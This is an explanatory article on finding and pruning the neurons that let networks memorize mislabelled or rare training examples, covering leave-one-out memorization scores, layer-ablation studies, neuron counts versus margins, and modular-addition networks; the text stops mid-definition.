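# Pruning memorizing neurons: what removing parts of a neural network shows about what it has learned

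## What it means for a network to memorize an example

Pruning memorizing neurons is a way to study trained neural networks, and sometimes to repair them. Researchers look for the neurons or weights that a network needs to reproduce particular training examples, delete them, and measure what the network can still do. If the network can no longer reproduce those examples but otherwise works as before, that is evidence that it relied on the deleted parts to remember them. This matters in practice for privacy (a language model may be able to reproduce someone's phone number) and for bad data (an image classifier may have memorized thousands of wrong labels). Researchers also want to know whether what a network has learned is stored in identifiable places at all.

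A neural network is a calculation made of simple units, called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products, applies a simple function to the sum and passes the result on. Image classifiers are often convolutional, which means they slide small filters across the picture. Each filter produces a grid of outputs called a channel. *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (Maini, Mozer and colleagues, 2023) counts each channel as one neuron.

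Training sets a network's weights but does not change how its neurons are arranged. For example, to train a network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes such as airplanes and trucks, the training procedure runs a labelled photograph through the network, compares the output with the label, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the label more likely. It repeats this many thousands of times. Each setting of the weights determines a classifier, and learning consists in finding a good setting (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026, *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*). Training accuracy is the share of training photographs on which the output matches the label. Test accuracy is the same share on photographs not used in training, and a network with high test accuracy is said to generalize.

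### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed that a neural network flexible enough to fit random labels can also fit real data perfectly and do well on new cases. Classical statistics treats a perfect fit to the training data as a warning sign, because a model that flexible is expected to fit the noise too and do badly on new cases. The researchers replaced all the training labels in CIFAR-10 with random ones and trained standard networks on the result without changing any settings. One of them, a small version of the Inception network with about 1.6 million weights, reached 100% training accuracy on the random labels, but its test accuracy was 9.78%, no better than guessing. With the true labels, the same network reached 100% on the training set and 85.75% on the test set. Random labels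 made training only modestly slower. On ImageNet, which has over a million images and 1,000 categories, a larger network fitted 95.20% of the random labels.

So training accuracy can't show whether a network has learned to recognize frogs or has stored a list of answers. In an experiment more useful for pruning, Zhang and colleagues corrupted only some of the labels. The networks fitted the whole training set at every level of corruption, but as corruption increased, test error rose steadily towards 90%, the error rate of random guessing. At moderate levels of corruption, then, the same set of weights holds both a working rule for telling frogs from trucks and arbitrary exceptions to it. Pruning experiments test whether the two can be separated.

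Researchers disagree about how surprising this should be. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, reproduced the CIFAR-10 result with a Gaussian process, a much older statistical method, which also fitted noisy labels perfectly and still generalized reasonably well. He argues that decades-old theory already covers such cases, since a very flexible model can generalize if it favors simple solutions among those that fit. Sterkenburg and colleagues object to all explanations of this kind because nobody has proved a link between the simplicity of an individual solution and its accuracy on new data. Wilson's error bounds are lower for simpler solutions, but simplicity is defined by a ranking that someone has to choose beforehand, and a badly chosen ranking makes the bound useless. Both sides accept that networks fit the noise but disagree about why they generalize,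 and neither account establishes where in the weights the noise ends up.

### The leave-one-out definition

A network may be right about a photograph of a cat because it trained on that photograph, or because it trained on thousands of other cats. Only the former is memorization. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, turned this intuition into a formula. For a training procedure $A$, a training set $S$, and the $i$-th example in it, with input $x_i$ and label $y_i$,

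$$\text{mem}(A,S,i)=\Pr_{h\sim A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i]-\Pr_{h\sim A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x_i)=y_i]$$

Here $h$ is a trained network and $S^{\setminus i}$ is the training set without example $i$. The probabilities come from the randomness of training, such as the random initial weights. The formula is how often the network gets the example right when trained on it, minus how often it gets it right when trained without it.

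Suppose someone trains 100 networks with a certain photograph in the training set and 100 without it. If 98 of the first group and 12 of the second label the photograph correctly, its score is 0.98 − 0.12 = 0.86. An ordinary photograph of a cat might score 1.00 − 0.97 = 0.03. Feldman counts a label as memorized when the score exceeds a fixed threshold, such as 0.5.

The mean memorization score equals the expected gap between training and test accuracy. This is because an example left out of training is in effect a test example, so the probabilities of success without it average out to test accuracy. For the Inception network trained on true labels, the gap of about 14 points implies a mean score near 0.14. On random labels, the mean score is near 0.90.

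The definition describes the average result of a training procedure over many runs, whereas pruning operates on one trained network. A score of 0.86 is a reason to expect that the network being pruned has memorized the photograph, but it doesn't identify which weights are responsible.

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, calculated that scoring 50,000 examples for memorization one by one, with a standard deviation below 0.1, would take millions of training runs. They instead estimated the scores by training many networks, each on a random 70% of the data, using 2,000 networks for ImageNet and 4,000 for each of two smaller datasets. Any given example is then in the training data of roughly 70% of the networks, and comparing those networks with the rest gives its score. The same networks can be used to score every example.

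### Mislabelled and atypical examples

Most pruning experiments deliberately introduce label noise by giving a known share of the training examples wrong labels, which lets researchers identify memorized examples without training a second network for comparison. Maini and colleagues change 10% of the labels to an incorrect class chosen at random. Suppose a photograph of a frog is labeled "truck". The other frogs in the training set train the network to output "frog", so a network that never trained on this photograph would almost never output "truck" for it. If the finished network does, it has memorized the example.

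The method used to corrupt labels slightly affects how many end up wrong. Zhang and colleagues draw each replacement at random from all ten classes, including the true one, so about a tenth of their "corrupted" labels are still correct. In *To Grok or Not to Grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) use the same method with small networks that learn modular addition (add two numbers, divide by a fixed number such as 97, and keep the remainder). With 97 possible answers, the replacement is rarely the correct one.

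Atypical examples are the other kind of memorized example. They have correct labels but look so unlike the rest of their class that the network gets them right only because it trained on them. One might be a photo of a bird taken from an odd angle and half hidden in leaves. These examples are harder to work with because researchers have to find them rather than plant them in the data. Maini and colleagues use a published consistency score, which estimates how often networks that did not train on an example get it right, and treat every example that scores below 0.5 as atypical. Feldman and Zhang note that this score is typically one minus their own memorization estimate.

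Forgetting a mislabelled example has a different effect from forgetting a rare one. A network that forgets the frog's false label may start to label the image correctly, whereas one that forgets the odd bird makes a new mistake on that photograph and perhaps on others, since Feldman argues that memorizing rare examples helps with similar cases in new data. Memorization scores do not distinguish between the two kinds. Feldman and Zhang found a mixture of atypical images, outliers and labelling errors among the high-scoring examples. High scores are not rare, at least on ImageNet, where about 32% of the training examples scored 0.3 or more. Success in deleting planted errors is therefore weak evidence about what happens to memorized examples in general, because planted errors are the examples a network can forget with the least harm.

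### Verbatim memorization in language models

A language model predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time instead of assigning class labels, so its memorized examples are passages. Training a second large model to leave out one passage is rarely practical. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) uses a test that needs only the model and its training data. A string $s$ is extractable with $k$ tokens of context if the training data contains a $k$-token string $p$ immediately followed by $s$, and the model, prompted with $p$, produces exactly $s$ when it takes the most likely token at every step (greedy decoding). In the paper's example, the training data contains "My phone number is 555-6789", and the number is extractable if the model completes "My phone number is" with "555-6789".

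Carlini and colleagues require the model to reproduce the next 50 tokens exactly. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023) uses a 32-token prompt and a 32-token continuation. It also scores partial matches by the share of continuation tokens that the model gets right, and a score of 1 means that the passage is extractable.

Extractable text is not always memorized in Feldman's sense. As a control, Carlini and colleagues tested GPT-2 on passages from a collection it had not trained on. It completed about 6% of them, mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and stock phrases, while a model of similar size that had trained on that collection completed 40%. So some extractable text is merely predictable. The two definitions also differ when a passage is repeated many times. If it occurs 800 times in the training data, deleting one copy changes almost nothing, so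 its leave-one-out score is near zero even though the model can recite it.

A failed extraction is weaker evidence that a passage wasn't memorized than a successful one is that it was, because a longer prompt may succeed where a shorter one failed. Carlini and colleagues could extract 33% of their test sequences from a model with 6 billion weights using 50 tokens of prompt, and 65% using 450 tokens. (They had deliberately over-represented repeated passages, so these are not rates for the training data as a whole.) Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, can also cause a failure. If the model is nearly certain of 31 tokens out of 32, but at the remaining position gives the right token a probability of 40% and a rival 45%, the passage fails the exact-match test. Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026), in *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, call the yes-or-no test brittle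 for this kind of reason, and follow recent practice in scoring the log-probability of the whole continuation instead. Their cut-off for 32 tokens works out at an average probability of about 61% per token, which the passage above would easily exceed. This matters for pruning because a small change in one token's probability can make a passage fail the exact-match test while nearly all of it remains in the weights.

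### Ablation and pruning

Ablating a neuron means switching it off in a trained network, usually by setting its output to zero, and running the network again. The next layer multiplies that output by its weights, so an output of zero contributes nothing. All other weights stay the same. Ablation is a test that the experimenter can undo, whereas pruning permanently removes single weights or whole neurons.

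Engineers have long pruned networks to save memory and computation, looking for parts they can remove without lowering accuracy. Pruning to delete memorized examples instead targets parts that matter a great deal, but only for certain examples. Making a network smaller does not by itself prevent memorization. When Maini and colleagues trained a sparse network with only 40% of the usual parameters on CIFAR-10 with label noise, it still fitted 99.8% of the mislabelled examples.

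### Four accuracies

A single accuracy figure cannot show whether a removal has worked. It takes four:

- accuracy on the clean training examples, which should stay high;
- accuracy on the mislabelled examples against their wrong labels, which measures how much memorized material is left and should fall;
- accuracy on those same examples against their true labels, which shows what the network outputs in place of the memory;
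- accuracy on test data, which should hold steady or rise.

The easiest step to skip is scoring the mislabelled examples against their true labels. A network that no longer outputs "truck" for a frog image mislabelled "truck" might output "frog" or "ship". Either way it has lost the memorized label, but only "frog" suggests that it had also learned a general rule that is still intact. Doshi and colleagues found that, under some training conditions, networks gave the true sums for examples whose labels were wrong.

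Suppose a training set for a ten-class task has 1,000 examples, of which 100 are mislabelled, and the network has fitted all of them. The percentages below are invented.

| | Clean | Mislabelled, wrong labels | Mislabelled, true labels | Test | All training labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 100 | 100 | 0 | 80 | 100 |
| Perfect removal | 100 | 0 | 80 | 80 | 90 |
| Memory gone, output arbitrary | 100 | 10 | 10 | 80 | 91 |
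| Wrong neurons removed | 89 | 100 | 0 | 71 | 90 |

Perfect removal lowers training accuracy from 100% to 90%, as intended, because the network's predictions now differ from exactly the 100 false labels. Its accuracy on the true labels of those images is 80%, not 100%, because it should classify a forgotten photograph about as well as the test photographs, which it never trained on. Doshi and colleagues give the general rule that if a fraction $\xi$ of the labels is corrupted, training accuracy without memorization levels off near $100(1-\xi)$%. They allow a margin of a few percentage points when classifying their networks, partly because a network will occasionally match a false label by chance.

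The bottom row of the table has the same 90%. There the removal destroyed 100 clean examples and left every false label in place.

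## Which layers and neurons hold mislabelled images

If a network outputs "truck" for a photograph of a frog because the photograph was mislabelled in training, some of its weights must differ from those of a network that never trained on it. In 2023, Maini and colleagues looked for the difference, first layer by layer and then neuron by neuron, and concluded that false labels depend on a handful of neurons scattered through the network. Researchers had long suspected the last few layers instead, reasoning that early layers detect features many images share, such as edges and textures, and that exceptions come in only where the network turns features into a class. The evidence against the last layers is good, but the evidence for a handful of neurons is weaker, because the results would have been much the same if each false label were spread across many neurons but scored only slightly higher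 than other labels.

### Why researchers suspected the last layers

Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, measured the layer at which a network's prediction for an image is effectively settled. They ran the training images through a trained network and recorded the outputs of successive layers. For a given image and layer, they found the 30 training images with the most similar outputs and took a vote among their labels. The image's prediction depth is the earliest layer at which that vote and all later ones match the network's final answer. Mislabelled or confusing images have a larger prediction depth than typical ones.

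To see what happens to false labels, they randomized 40% of the labels in CIFAR-10 and trained VGG16, a standard convolutional network. In the early layers, the votes tended to place mislabelled images in their original class, and they shifted to the false labels only in later layers. During training, the network also gave many of these images their true labels first and learned the false ones later.

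Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021) reached a similar conclusion with a different method in *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks*. They shuffled some of the labels in CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and trained a version of VGG16 until it fitted nearly all of them. For each label, they treated a layer's outputs for the images with that label as a cloud of points, and they measured how easily a flat boundary could separate the clouds. This measure, called capacity, is $P/N$, where $N$ is the number of dimensions in the layer's output and $P$ is the largest number of clouds that can be split at random into two groups and still, in most cases, be separated by a flat boundary. Tight, low-dimensional clouds give a high capacity.

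The images with shuffled labels were grouped once by their false labels and once by their true ones. In the early layers of the fully trained network, the true-label groups looked much as they had before the network memorized anything. The false-label groups became separable abruptly in the last layers, where the true-label groups became less separable.

Stephenson and colleagues also changed the weights. They trained a network for 1,000 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training set), then reset one layer's weights to their values at an earlier epoch. Resetting only the final convolutional layer, and leaving the three layers after it unchanged, raised accuracy on test images to more than 90% of the best accuracy reached earlier in training.

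The votes and the clouds show where a false label becomes visible, but the network may start to produce it in an earlier layer. Suppose an early layer shifts the frog's outputs slightly in an unusual direction, too little to change which images have the most similar outputs, and a late layer amplifies the shift until the network answers "truck". The votes would change only at the late layer, even though undoing the early shift would also remove the false label. The rewinding experiment avoids this problem, but the 90% figure is for test accuracy, which can recover while a network still gives many of its false labels.

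### Three tests of single layers

Maini and colleagues tested two convolutional networks, ResNet-9 and the deeper ResNet-50, and a small vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. They trained them for 50 epochs on CIFAR-10, MNIST (handwritten digits) and SVHN (photographed house numbers).

The first test, gradient accounting, measures how hard each group of examples pushes on each layer during training. The gradient of the loss lists how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, and training moves the weights in the opposite direction. The researchers computed one gradient for the clean examples, $g_c$, and one for the mislabelled examples, $g_n$, separately for each layer. They compared the lengths of the two, adjusted for the number of weights in the layer, and their directions, using

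$$\cos(g_c,g_n)=\frac{g_c\cdot g_n}{\|g_c\|\,\|g_n\|}$$

which is 1 when the gradients point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite ways.

In every layer, the mislabelled 10% of examples contributed about as much gradient as the clean 90% combined, so a mislabelled example contributed roughly ten times as much as a clean one. The two gradients also opposed each other, with a cosine similarity below −0.75 in all layers for most of epochs 10 to 30.

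These two findings are connected, because two gradients can nearly cancel only if they are about equal in length and opposite in direction, however many examples each comes from. (With equal lengths and a cosine of −0.95, the sum is about a third as long as either.) Maini and colleagues note that the total gradient was much smaller than either part, so the near-equal lengths mostly show that training was balancing two opposing pressures on the weights. They are evidence against the idea that only the last layers change to fit false labels, but a layer can receive a large gradient without storing anything.

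The second test repeats the rewinding experiment but scores clean and mislabelled training images separately. Until epoch 30, the networks gave fewer than 20% of the mislabelled images their false labels. Rewinding the last layers to an epoch before 30 had little effect, although it should have erased most of the memorized labels if those layers held them. The layers that mattered most varied with the network and the data. In ResNet-50, for example, they were the third group of layers on CIFAR-10 and the fourth on MNIST. These layers also tended to be the ones that clean images needed, so rewinding them did not isolate the memorized labels.

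This conflicts with what Stephenson and colleagues found, and nobody seems to have established why. They used a different network and a dataset with ten times as many classes, trained for twenty times as many epochs, and judged success by test accuracy. Any of these differences could explain the conflict.

Another problem with rewinding is that layers learn at different speeds. A layer that had almost finished changing by epoch 20 will look unimportant when rewound to that epoch, whatever it stores. The third test avoids this by resetting one layer to its random starting weights, freezing all the others, and training the reset layer for up to 20 epochs on clean examples only. The researchers then check whether the network still gives the mislabelled images their false labels.

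For most layers, including the last few, accuracy on the false labels returned to nearly 100%. The network labelled the frog "truck" again, although the reset layer's new weights were learned without the frog photograph. The information must therefore have come from the frozen layers. The reset layer is redundant in the sense that the network didn't need its old weights to remember the false label.

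It would prove much less if the false labels didn't come back. The reset layer may have held them, or retraining may have found settings for that layer that handle the clean images but don't reproduce the false labels, even though other settings would do both with the same frozen layers. The second happened with layer 5 of the ResNet-9 trained on MNIST. Partway through retraining, the network gave over 70% of the mislabelled digits their false labels, but by the end it did so for fewer than 10%. Layer 5 would have looked essential from the final figure alone, but the frozen layers held enough to recover most of the false labels.

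The retraining test can show that a layer isn't needed to produce the false labels, but it can't show that a layer stores them. It found that the last few layers aren't needed, which is the strongest evidence against the older view. It does not show that memories are spread evenly over the other layers. Retraining layers 4 and 5 of the ResNet-9 often failed to recover the false labels, and Maini and colleagues describe those layers as important for mislabelled images. The test also resets one layer at a time, so if two layers each held enough to produce the false label, both would look redundant.

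When the researchers repeated the test with atypical examples, retraining any layer on only typical images brought accuracy on the atypical ones back to a high level at some point during the retraining. They conclude that networks spread their memory of atypical examples more widely than their memory of wrong labels.

### Searching for the neurons behind one image

Next, Maini and colleagues asked how many neurons they would have to switch off before the network changed its answer for a single image. They used a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10 with 10% label noise, and tested 1,000 mislabelled and 1,000 clean images. Trying every combination of channels would take far too long, so they used a greedy search, which picks the most promising neuron at each step and never goes back on a choice:

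1. Add random noise to the image five times and average the network's outputs for the five noisy copies.
2. Use the gradient to find the neuron that most affects the loss on this image relative to its effect on the average loss over other training images.
3. Set that neuron's output to zero.
4. If the network still gives the image its training label, repeat from step 1 with the reduced network.

For an image $x_i$ with training label $y_i$ (the false label, if the image is mislabelled), step 2 picks neuron $j$ in layer $l$ by

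$$\arg\max_{l,j}\left[\nabla_{\theta_l}\left(\ell(\bar F(x_i),y_i)-\frac{1}{n}L(S,\bar F)\right)\right]_j$$

Here $\theta_l$ stands for the weights of layer $l$, $\bar F$ for the network with its outputs averaged over the noisy copies, $\ell$ for the loss on the target image, and $L(S,\bar F)/n$ for the average loss over the $n$ training examples, which the researchers estimate from a random batch. Without the subtracted term, the search would tend to select neurons that the network needs to classify every image, since switching those off makes it fail on the target image too.

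Averaging over noisy copies of the image makes the gradient search much less likely to pick neurons whose removal changes the answer only for one exact arrangement of pixels. Without the noise, the search could find such neurons because networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are images with tiny, carefully chosen changes that make the network give a wrong answer.

On average, it took the removal of 5.1 neurons to change the network's answer for a mislabelled image and 15.7 for a clean one. For more than 90% of the mislabelled images, removing fewer than 10 was enough. These averages are upper limits on the true minimum, because a better search might find smaller sets. The search is greedy, and it relies on the gradient, which predicts only the effect of a small change, while setting a channel to zero can be a large one.

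Accuracy on the rest of the training set was also about 10 percentage points higher after removing the neurons for a mislabelled image than after removing those for a clean one. For both kinds of image, the neurons were scattered over several layers, mostly the same ones. If the last layers specialized in exceptions, the neurons for mislabelled images should have clustered there.

Maini and colleagues suggest using the count to find labelling errors, by flagging any image whose predicted label changes after only a few removals. This gave an AUC of 0.89, meaning that a randomly chosen mislabelled image has a lower count than a randomly chosen clean one about 89% of the time. Two existing methods, based on how late the network learns an example and how quickly it forgets it, scored 0.87 and 0.93. The count therefore helps identify wrong labels, but it takes much more computation than recording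 when the network learned each example.

### Few neurons or a small margin?

The researchers read the low count as evidence that few neurons are responsible for each false label. But a count of removals depends on two things. Let $m$ be the margin, the difference between the network's score for its chosen class and its score for the runner-up, and let $d$ be the average amount by which one removal reduces that margin. The answer changes after roughly

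$$k\approx\frac{m}{d}$$

removals. If the false label depends on a few special neurons, $d$ is large and $k$ is small. But $k$ is also small if $m$ is small and no neuron is special at all.

Suppose a network spreads its support for every label evenly over hundreds of channels, and removing any one channel lowers the margin by one point. The network's prediction would change after about 15 removals for a correctly labelled frog image with a margin of 15, and after about 5 for a mislabelled one with a margin of 5. These invented numbers almost exactly match the published averages, even though nothing in this network is localized.

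*The Missing Margin* (Theunissen, Mouton and Davel, 2023) found that mislabelled images had clearly smaller margins on average than clean images in the same networks. The margin was how far a training image had to move in pixel space before two classes tied. Theunissen and colleagues trained simple networks on MNIST with 20% of the labels wrong, and convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with 10% wrong, which is close to the setting of the neuron search. For 10,000 images per network, they searched for the nearest tie with each of the nine other classes and kept the shortest distance.

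They think this is because a mislabelled frog lies close to many correctly labelled frogs. The network has to output "truck" for one and "frog" for the others, so the boundary has to pass between them. This is probably only part of the explanation. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) found that an image's distance to the nearest training image of another class affected its margin but did not fully account for it.

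These margins are measured in pixels, but the neuron search depends on the gap between class scores. The two need not be correlated, though they probably are here. Baldock and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 test images with a greater prediction depth tended to have a smaller score margin (correlation −0.70) and a smaller pixel margin (−0.69). Mislabelled training images tend to have a large prediction depth, so their score margins are likely to be small too.

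This also weakens the original case for the last layers. Baldock and colleagues trained one network in the normal way and another with a loss that doesn't reward large score margins. The average margin was about 16 in the first network and about 0.0002 in the second, where images of the same class came together only in the very last layers. The researchers caution that the change in training may have had other effects, but a small margin alone may be enough to make an image look as if the last layers had handled it.

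The AUC of 0.89 does not help decide between the two explanations either, because a count of removals that merely tracked the margin could also detect wrong labels. *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking* (2020) proposes finding wrong labels from the margin alone, averaged over all training epochs, on the hypothesis that mislabelled examples have smaller margins than clean ones.

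The controls in the neuron search rule out some other explanations. Averaging over noisy copies makes it unlikely that the label changed because of a quirk of the exact pixels, and the penalty for harming other images makes it unlikely that the search changed the label by damaging the whole network. The researchers also averaged the counts over 30 training runs, so the gap between 5.1 and 15.7 is not an accident of one set of starting weights. None of these controls makes the margins of the two groups equal. The smaller damage to other images is also hard to interpret, since removing five channels should do less harm than removing sixteen, whatever the channels store.

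Maini and colleagues do not report three comparisons that would help. The first would pair each mislabelled image with a clean image that has the same score margin, and check whether the mislabelled one still needs fewer removals. The second would remove five random channels from the same layers and count how often the false label survives. The third would remove the five neurons found for one mislabelled frog and check whether the other mislabelled images keep their false labels. If most of them lost those labels too, the five neurons would be a weak point that all memorized images share, not the place where the network stores that one image. Maini and colleagues went on to train networks that keep memorization in neurons chosen in advance, which shows that such an arrangement is possible but not that ordinary training produces it.

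The search in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* can't be used on some networks, because it removes neurons until the predicted class label changes. *Localizing Memorization in SSL Vision Encoders* (2024) points out that image networks trained without labels have no such output, so there is no clear point at which to stop removing neurons.

### Text classifiers and later tests

The results on layers have held up better than the count of neurons, partly because later researchers tested them more carefully. In the most thorough follow-up, *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, Dankers and Titov (2024) trained four 12-layer language models (the small versions of BERT, OPT, Pythia and GPT-Neo) further on each of 12 text classification tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive or whether one sentence follows from another. They gave 15% of the training examples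 in each task a wrong label.

They used four methods to find the layers involved. The first was the retraining test. In the second, layer swapping, they replaced layers of the network with the same layers from a twin that had trained on the correct labels in the same order. In the third, they measured the gradient in each layer for forgetting the false labels. In the fourth, probing, they trained a small classifier on each layer's outputs to tell clean examples from mislabelled ones.

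Before using the methods, they checked them on cases where they knew the answer. They trained networks in such a way that the task with false labels could change only two layers, the first two, the middle two or the last two, and asked each method to find them. Retraining and swapping were almost always right. Gradients and probing put one of the correct layers first only slightly more than 60% of the time, and for Pythia the gradients did little better than guessing. This is a reason to give less weight to the gradient accounting of Maini and colleagues than to their retraining test. (Dankers and Titov add that the check suited retraining and swapping particularly well, so these may be less accurate in ordinary networks.)

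No single layer held the false labels. For most combinations of model and task, changing any one layer erased less than 15% as many of them as changing all 12 did. For the two tasks that Dankers and Titov examined most closely, they had to change between 7 and 10 layers of OPT to erase the false labels completely. The average error on clean examples was only 0.3% after the swaps, so general damage does not explain the loss of the false labels. Changing several neighboring layers together can also expose memories that survive the loss of any one of them, a case that the tests on image networks left open.

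Early layers generally mattered more than late ones, contrary to the older view. To see why, Dankers and Titov drew a line between the average positions of two classes and tracked where the mislabelled examples fell along it at each layer. The examples started to drift from their true class towards their false one in the first layers, but in many tasks they did not pass the halfway point until much later. Replacing the bottom six layers stopped the drift in every task, while replacing the top six stopped it in only a few.

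A gradual drift of this kind would explain much of the disagreement over image networks. Methods that look for the point where the false label overtakes the true one will tend to point to late layers, while methods that change the weights can also detect the early layers where the drift begins. This doesn't show that the early layers store the false labels. A late layer may store them but respond only to a very particular input, which replacing the early layers would alter.

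The results also partly support the older view. The better a model did on new examples of a task, the later in the network memorization tended to occur, with correlations of 0.54 to 0.75 depending on the measures used. Perhaps a network that has learned a good general rule applies it first and makes exceptions afterwards, while one without a good rule treats the mislabelled examples differently from the start. Dankers and Titov used pretrained models and artificial label noise. They analysed the mislabelled examples as a group, so individual memories could be more concentrated than the averages show.

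Studies of other kinds of memorized examples also found memorization mainly outside the last layers. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) studied correctly labelled images from minority groups, which lack a misleading cue that most images in their class share. The neurons that mattered most for these images were spread over several early layers. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) studied passages that the Pythia models can recite and found that the lower layers were the most involved.

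In at least one clear case, a network produces memorized wrong answers mainly in its late layers. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained a four-layer transformer, the type of network behind language models, to add four-digit numbers, and gave 5% of the sums wrong answers. They applied the network's final output step to each layer in turn to see what answer it would give if it stopped there. For the sums with wrong answers, layer 2 gave the correct first digit about half the time and the false one about 10% of the time. By layer 3, the correct digit had almost disappeared and the false one appeared nearly every time.

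To find the neurons responsible, Du and colleagues replaced neuron outputs in the finished network with those from a copy saved before it had memorized anything. Replacing those in the higher layers removed much of the memorization and barely affected the network's answers to new sums. The single neuron that mattered most for the false sum 3536 + 4028 = 6108 had an output of 2.07 on that input before memorization and 0.18 afterwards. Before memorization, this neuron had responded strongly to any sum between 2,000 and 4,000 or between 7,000 and 9,000, and it largely kept that pattern afterwards, so it was not set aside for the false sum.

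## Modular addition: neurons that memorize and neurons that compute the rule

Nobody knows what weights a network should have once it has learned to recognize objects in photographs, so experiments on photographs have to identify memorizing neurons by removing them and seeing what changes. This made the low neuron counts of Maini and colleagues hard to interpret. Modular addition is easier to study because weights that compute the rule can be written down, and trained networks come close to them. Researchers can therefore score each neuron by how well it fits the rule, without using the mislabelled examples, and then check whether the neurons that don't fit are the ones that store the false labels. Doshi and colleagues did this and found the cleanest separation of memory and rule yet seen in a network trained in the ordinary way, though the network was very small and the rule very simple.

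### The task and the network

The task is to compute $(m+n) \bmod p$, where $m$ and $n$ are whole numbers from 0 to $p-1$. With $p=97$, the pair (60, 50) adds up to 110, and the answer is 13, the remainder after dividing by 97. There are $97^2=9{,}409$ pairs. Researchers train the network on some of them and test it on the others.

The network receives the numbers as arbitrary symbols, so nothing in the input indicates that 60 comes after 59. It has one layer of $N$ hidden neurons, and each neuron $k$ has three lists of 97 weights. The list $U_k$ has one weight for each possible value of $m$, $V_k$ has one for each possible value of $n$, and $W_k$ has one for each possible answer. For a given pair, the neuron adds the two matching input weights and squares the sum. The network's score for an answer $q$ is

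$$f_q(m,n)=\sum_{k=1}^{N}W_{qk}\,(U_{km}+V_{kn})^2$$

and its output is the answer with the highest score. Most networks use a different function in place of the square, usually ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. Squaring makes the algebra tractable.

### Weights that add

Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, gave a formula for weights that solve the task. All three lists are waves:

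$$U_{km}=A\cos\left(\tfrac{2\pi}{p}\sigma_k m+a_k\right),\quad V_{kn}=A\cos\left(\tfrac{2\pi}{p}\sigma_k n+b_k\right),\quad W_{qk}=A\cos\left(\tfrac{2\pi}{p}\sigma_k q+a_k+b_k\right)$$

The whole number $\sigma_k$ is the neuron's frequency, the number of complete waves that fit into its 97 weights. The phases $a_k$ and $b_k$ are random and set where the first two waves start, and the phase of the third wave must be their sum. $A$ only sets the overall scale.

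To see why this works, write $x$ and $y$ for the angles in the first two cosines. Squaring $\cos x+\cos y$ produces, among other terms, $2\cos x\cos y$, which equals $\cos(x+y)+\cos(x-y)$. The angle $x+y$ depends on $m$ and $n$ only through their sum, so the squaring has done the addition. The output weight then multiplies this term by a third cosine:

$$\cos(x+y)\cos\left(\tfrac{2\pi}{p}\sigma_k q+a_k+b_k\right)=\tfrac12\cos\left(\tfrac{2\pi}{p}\sigma_k(m+n-q)\right)+\tfrac12\cos\left(\tfrac{2\pi}{p}\sigma_k(m+n+q)+2a_k+2b_k\right)$$

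In the first term on the right, the phases have cancelled. Every other term in the full expansion still contains a random phase.

If $q$ is the right answer, $m+n-q$ is either 0 or 97, and the phase-free cosine is 1 for neurons of every frequency, so their contributions add up to $N/2$ (in units of $A^3$). If $q$ is wrong, the cosine varies with the neuron's frequency. For the pair (60, 50), the right answer is 13. A neuron with frequency 1 gives the wrong answer 14 a cosine of 0.998, almost the same as for 13, while a neuron with frequency 48 gives 14 a cosine of about −0.999. Over the full set of frequencies, the cosines for 14 cancel almost exactly.

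The terms with random phases are as likely to be negative as positive, so their total grows only as the square root of the number of neurons. With 500 neurons, the right answer gets about 250 from the phase-free terms, while the random ones typically add or subtract about 22. With 10 neurons, the figures would be 5 and 3, and the network would often be wrong. Once the full set of frequencies is present, extra neurons repeat them with different phases, which improves the cancellation.

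So no neuron can add by itself. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the computation as a majority vote among individually unreliable neurons. In a 512-neuron ReLU network trained on addition modulo 23, the neurons covered all 11 nonzero frequencies, with phases spread almost evenly within each frequency. Evenly spaced phases cancel the neurons' errors better than random phases do, which fits Gromov's finding that trained networks reach perfect accuracy with fewer neurons than his formula needs.

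### Grokking

Training often finds these weights late. The network first reaches 100% accuracy on the training pairs, while its accuracy on the other pairs stays low and rises sharply only after many more steps. Power, Burda and colleagues reported this in 2022 and called it grokking. Gromov found that the periodic pattern is absent when the network first fits its training pairs and appears during the later rise. He observed grokking with plain gradient descent and no regularization (methods that discourage a network from fitting its training data too closely), but regularization made it happen sooner and with fewer training pairs.

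*Why Do You Grok?*, by Mohamadi, Li and colleagues, studies the delay theoretically. Early in training, a network is in the "kernel regime", where it behaves roughly like a simpler method that cannot learn new features, but it eventually leaves this regime. The paper proves that a network in the kernel regime can't do well on modular addition unless it has trained on at least a fixed fraction of all possible pairs.

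The jump in test accuracy is weak evidence by itself that a network has stopped memorizing and started to use a rule. Levi et al. (2024), in *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, show that a late rise can be an artifact of measuring accuracy, which doesn't reflect any improvement in an answer until the answer becomes right. For modular addition, the weights provide a separate check. In Gromov's networks, the weights gradually became more periodic from the start of training, and did so much faster around the time of the jump.

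### Scoring neurons by periodicity

The measure of periodicity is the inverse participation ratio (IPR), which Gromov took over from physics. A Fourier transform rewrites a list of 97 weights as a mixture of waves and gives the strength $\tilde w_r$ of each frequency $r$. The IPR of the list is

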